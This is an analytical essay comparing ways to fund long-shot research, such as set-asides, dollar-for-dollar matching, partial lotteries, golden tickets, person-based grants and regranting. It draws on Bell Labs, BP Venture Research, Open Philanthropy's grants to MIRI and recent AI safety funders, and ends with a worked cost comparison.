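In *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature*, the astronomer Abraham Loeb (2012) proposed that funding agencies give about 20 percent of their money to centres of excellence for research with no set goals. He thinks agencies favour safe projects because they have to justify their spending to taxpayers within a few years. NASA, for instance, asks applicants to list the milestones they expect to reach, which they can't do for unexpected discoveries.

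In the early 1960s, a NASA panel turned down an X-ray telescope because it thought the telescope would detect only stars like the Sun. The first X-ray astronomy satellite flew after a decade of delay, and X-ray astronomers have since found black holes swallowing matter, the remains of exploded stars and clusters of galaxies. A set-aside for long shots could have paid for the telescope without anyone having to predict these discoveries.

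Loeb's main evidence is Bell Labs, the American telephone company's laboratory. Between the 1930s and the 1970s it gave creative scientists a lot of freedom, and they produced the transistor, information theory and the solar cell. Loeb says the company spent only a small fraction of its revenue on high-risk research. But it had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, so it had the money to wait for results. Loeb doesn't mention companies that tried the same thing and got nothing, or explain why the share should be 20 percent instead of 5 or 40.

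He wants open research to stay close to data, because he thinks theorists who go without data for too long can produce "speculative theory bubbles". His set-aside would therefore suit a new telescope better than pure mathematics or a theory of off switches.

Money set aside for long shots can end up going to safe projects, as could happen with the half of UKRI's money that goes to curiosity-driven research. Setting aside a fixed share may also push a funder to back poor projects in a year with few good ones, unless the funder can save the money for later.

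American particle physicists have suggested protecting research on any topic when politicians add money for their own priorities. Carneiro, Diurba and colleagues (2022) propose in *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* that the government match any new targeted funding dollar for dollar with new money for research of any kind. If Congress wanted to spend an extra $100 million on quantum technology, it would also have to provide $100 million for this unrestricted research. If it had only $100 million to add, each would get $50 million.

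This corrects a more gradual loss of funding, in which a field's budget seems healthy because it includes growing spending on new priorities. Funding for core research in American particle physics fell $21 million short of keeping up with inflation between 2016 and 2019, even though it included $27.5 million of new spending on quantum information. The rest of core research therefore did even worse. Carneiro and colleagues add that targeted money often doesn't fund the work it was meant for. They say that after the United States launched a nanotechnology programme in 2000, existing researchers used much of the money to continue what they were already doing.

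No government seems to have tried the matching rule, and it has a loophole. It covers only new money, so Congress could cut open research one year and count restoring the funds as a match the next. Congress also often authorises more science funding than it later provides, so the matching half might never arrive. The proposal comes from a paper about lobbying for particle physics, a field that would benefit from it.

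### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the unsound proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. This helps long shots that reviewers consider sound but would never rank first. Suppose 100 proposals pass, 10 of them are long shots, and there is money for 20. On average two long shots will win, and the chance that none will is about one in ten. A long shot that keeps entering will probably win eventually, which it couldn't do under strict priority.

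Carneiro and colleagues also expect lotteries to save time. According to surveys they cite, American professors spend more than four hours a week writing grant proposals, and those who lead funded projects spend nearly 40 percent of a standard working week on grants and their administration. In some competitions, the time applicants and reviewers spent was worth more than the grants. Applicants could write much less if they only had to show that their project was sound.

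However, their evidence is mostly about the faults of ordinary review, not what lotteries have achieved. A lottery can't help a novel proposal that reviewers have already rejected as unsound. It also gives an outstanding project no better chance than a merely good one. Fang and colleagues found that the NIH grants with the very best scores did better, so it might be wise for a funder to fund the top few proposals outright and draw lots for the rest. If applying becomes very easy, more people will apply, and everyone's chance will fall.

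Carneiro and colleagues also discuss dividing the money equally. They estimate that every researcher at an American university could get almost $600,000 over five years. A competitive award for early-career physicists pays $750,000 over the same period, but only about a tenth of applicants get it. An equal share would be generous for a mathematician, but a thousand physicists would have to pool their shares to raise $600 million for a large experiment.

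### Letting one person decide

Under a *golden ticket*, one reviewer can fund a project even if the rest of the panel opposes it. This could save a proposal that divides the panel and would lose if the funder averaged its marks. But a reviewer who dislikes strange ideas, or believes in the urgent-first rule, will use the ticket on something else. A reviewer could also use the ticket to help a friend, so the funder would need to know who backed which project and why.

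Some agencies give this power to full-time programme managers, following the model of ARPA, the American military research agency that rejected none of its projects under the Mansfield Amendment. ARPA's managers had broad freedom to back new or risky ideas. Carneiro and colleagues say this approach has worked in specific, limited settings, but object that it leaves decisions to a few people and doesn't guarantee more novelty. The NSF staff who left their high-risk money unspent had similar freedom, so the results depend heavily on whom the agency hires.

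### Backing people and starting small

A funder can also choose a scientist and let that person choose the projects. This avoids the demand for a foreseeable use, because the scientist doesn't have to say in advance what the research will be. The oil company BP tried this from 1980 to 1993 in a programme called Venture Research. Donald Braben, who led it, and several dozen other scientists described the results in a letter to The Times, *Innovative Science* (Braben, Allen and colleagues, 2015). They say the programme supported 37 groups for about £20 million and led to at least 14 major discoveries. Peer reviewers had previously rejected all the groups, with one possible exception.

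That comes to about £540,000 per group and £1.4 million per discovery, which would be remarkably cheap. But the man who ran the programme is also vouching for its discoveries, and the letter doesn't define "major" or give the number of applicants he turned down. The programme had no comparison group either. As with the Howard Hughes researchers, it may have succeeded because it chose exceptional people, who might have done as well with ordinary grants if reviewers had given them any.

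The letter also argues that almost all the scientists who won Nobel Prizes in the twentieth century began their work before about 1970, when few researchers had to write proposals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the prizes often come decades after the work, so anyone who began in 1985 had little time to win one before 2000.

Programmes set up to fund people tend to go back to funding projects. Carneiro and colleagues complain that reviewers for some American awards meant for promising individuals still concentrate on the details of the proposed research. Funders who do judge the person may rely on reputation, which disadvantages young or unknown researchers.

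Small first grants are one answer to that. In a scheme the particle physicists discussed, any scientist whose short proposal met a minimum standard would get about $20,000 for a year. Those who succeeded would automatically qualify for more, and finding that an idea was wrong would count as success. A funder could make 50 grants for $1 million and learn something about each applicant. This is the same staged funding that rescued the long shot in the vaccine example. However, $20,000 is much more useful to a theorist than to someone who needs a laboratory.

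### Several funders with different tastes

Having many independent funders limits the harm any one of them can do, as long as they don't all want the same things. If one of ten foundations adopts the urgent-first rule, an astronomer's chances of getting a grant hardly change. Carneiro and colleagues report that public attention to Katalin Karikó's rejected applications led to several new private funders, including the Arc Institute and Fast Grants. Each has raised tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody knows whether their donors will keep giving.

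Funders often follow one another, though. Winning one grant makes a scientist look safer to the next funder, and each rejection makes a scientist look worse. If ten funders ask the same few experts for advice, having ten may be little better than having one.

### Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to support MIRI's theoretical work on agency, which Open Philanthropy's own advisers mostly doubted. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four dealt with assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, and the fifth with how a computer system could reason reliably about programs like itself. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and one Open Philanthropy employee spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda.

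The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to AI that transformed society within 20 years. That possibility looks much more likely now than it did then.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. It thought its assessment might be wrong, because few people were qualified to judge the work, and it expected other funders to be less interested in MIRI than in most research it could support. It also wanted some people in the field to look for ways the standard approaches could fail. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

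Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, whereas the reviewers closest to a subject in the medical school experiment gave the lowest marks. Christiano may have understood the work better than the other advisers, but he may also have worked with MIRI on some of its older research, which would mean he wasn't a detached judge.

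MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. That may have been true, but it leaves a funder with no good way to tell a misunderstood long shot from a bad one. A small grant at least limits how much money the funder loses if it chooses wrong.

MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant so far and planned to double its research team again. Open Philanthropy then gave it $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017) and $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019. These grants came to $1.25 million and $1.33 million a year, close to the amount Open Philanthropy had first refused, so in effect it paid for the research in stages.

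### Coefficient Giving in 2026

Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, now has far more to spend. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this work says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Short AI timelines are one of the main reasons for the increase. Even so, its largest AI safety grant ever went to an organisation that emphasises theory.

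That organisation is Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that uses pure mathematics to study how AI models learn. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will get $108 million, plus another $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. Both conditions concern Resolution's growth rather than whether its theories work.

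Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". It hopes that any success would give people reasons to trust a very capable AI before anyone builds it. This strategy is close to what Weitzman recommended for a searcher with several unlikely approaches to one problem. It is less like exploratory research, because Resolution knows what it wants the theory to do.

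Resolution gives its research directors a lot of freedom to choose their own direction. It also stayed outside the AI companies, partly because it thinks their safety researchers find it hard to resist urgent problems, though it expects to be tempted by them too. A separate organisation in effect sets aside people's time for long shots, but its leaders could still move everyone to urgent work after the next incident.

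Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It decided 12 days after the first conversation. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that some of the best mathematicians might move to this kind of work.

Most researchers reach a large funder in more ordinary ways, such as by answering a call for proposals. For its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy worked with advisers to list promising research areas. The grants site Granted AI puts the budget at roughly $40 million, with more available if the applications are good enough. Such a list helps people who already have a suitable project, but it can't include ideas that no one has had yet. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said before it changed its name that his team had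 too few grantmakers, but had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

Depending on one large funder is risky, even a generous one. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund while it was still considering applications. Its *Request for Proposals* told applicants that the funder expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. The projects were on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, so even research with a clear use can lose its funder.

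The share of this money that reaches exploratory work is hard to estimate. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) counted $28 million of technical grants that year and found that 68 percent went to evaluations, which measure what AI models can do. That left about $9 million for everything else, including theory. But the count relied mostly on grant titles and is too old to support an estimate for 2026. The Resolution grant equals about 16 percent of $1 billion, but it also pays for experiments and may last several years.

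### Public money and small funders

The British government supports some of the same research through the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced it in July 2025 as a fund of over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The institute offers researchers from any discipline up to £1 million per project, and the average is about £450,000.

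Sixty separate projects spread the risk better than one large organisation can. But about a fifth of the money comes from a company whose products the research may criticise, so the fund is less independent than a purely public one would be.

*Regranting* is at the other end of the scale. Donors give money to chosen individuals, who pick projects on their own and publish their reasons. It resembles a golden ticket, except that the regrantor has a whole budget. In 2025, 13 regrantors on the platform Manifund gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 in grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, because someone who knows a field can often name one or two excellent people whom a foundation hasn't noticed.

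Manifund's best example is Timaeus, which received $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023, before Timaeus helped found Resolution. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values that early grant at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regranting has cost so far. The calculation credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023, for a return of 53 times.

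The 20 percent is a guess. If Timaeus deserved less than about 14 percent of the credit, the grant would no longer cover the cost of the whole programme. The calculation also counts raising money as success, although Resolution has only just begun its research. The example is better evidence that regrantors can spot people a large funder will later want to support, but Manifund chose it because it turned out well.

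In another Manifund grant, a donor from a training programme for AI safety researchers gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings academics from other fields into AI safety. The donor thought some of the research was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if the usual approaches failed or if there turned out to be more time. Existing institutions were neglecting this research, and large funders had been moving away from the theory of agency.

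The donor admitted not knowing how to evaluate such speculative research and preferred to rely on the judgement of PIBBSS's staff. That is reasonable for $25,000, but it means nobody outside the organisation had checked the ideas. The donor also worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream research, perhaps because it was easier to fund. If so, the need for funding can steer an organisation away from long shots before anyone writes a proposal.

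These funders are less varied than their number suggests. By the rough figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the money from the main AI safety funders in 2025 and is expected to supply a little over half in 2026. The figures count some money twice because large funders give to smaller ones. The expected fall in Coefficient Giving's share depends mostly on estimated totals for two other large funders, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation.

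Manifund (2025) also thinks that its regrantors' public comments probably helped Timaeus win money from another fund. Such influence is useful if the regrantors are right, but it makes the second funder's judgement less independent. A researcher whose work impresses neither the regrantors nor Coefficient Giving may have few other sources of funding.

### The weakest urgent grant

When a funder backs a long shot, the loss to urgent work depends on which urgent project goes without a grant. Suppose the funder with 100 to spend makes grants of 1 each and ranks all 120 urgent proposals correctly. The project ranked *k* is worth 5 − 0.04*k*, so the best is worth almost 5, the hundredth is worth 1 and the last is worth 0.2. If the funder spends the whole budget on the top 100 urgent projects, their total value is 298.

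Under the lottery in this table, the funder supports the top 60 urgent projects outright, then draws lots for the other 40 grants among the remaining 60 urgent proposals and the 20 long shots. In the matching example, the funder receives an extra 10 that would otherwise all have gone to urgent work, and has to give half of it to long shots.

| Design | Long shots funded | Urgent value lost | Loss per long shot |
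|---|---|---|---|
| Set-aside of 20 | 20 | 27.6 | 1.38 |
| Ten golden tickets, all used on long shots | 10 | 11.8 | 1.18 |
| Matching, with 10 of new money | 5 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| Lottery for the last 40 grants | 10 on average | 29.8 | 2.98 |

The set-aside takes 20 percent of the money but gives up only 9 percent of the value, because it displaces the weakest urgent grants. To make up for that loss, a long shot with a 2 percent chance of success would have to be worth at least 69 if it worked. That threshold is high, but it would be much higher if the long shots displaced the best urgent projects.

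The lottery loses more than the set-aside here because it also replaces some good urgent projects with worse urgent ones. If reviewers can't tell which of the 60 proposals in the draw are better, that extra loss disappears, and both methods lose 1.38 per long shot. The NIH evidence suggests that real reviewers are closer to this second case. The example also leaves out the time that a lottery would save.

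Grants to people cost as much as a set-aside of the same size, but they tie up the money for longer. If the funder spends its 20 a year on five-year grants, only about 4 becomes free each year for a new emergency. Programme managers also need salaries. With several independent funders, no single budget has to pay for every long shot, but each donor still gives up whatever else the money would have bought.

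In AI safety, staff time may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint on doing more, though it also expects to keep refusing some good proposals. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker spent 100 hours on a strange theory for a $500,000 grant to MIRI, and those hours couldn't go to a larger urgent grant. Small exploratory grants therefore take up a lot of a big foundation's staff time for the money they give out, which is a good reason to leave more of them to regrantors.

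Long shots also take researchers from other work. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, and admits it may be competing for the few experienced people whom new research groups need as founders.
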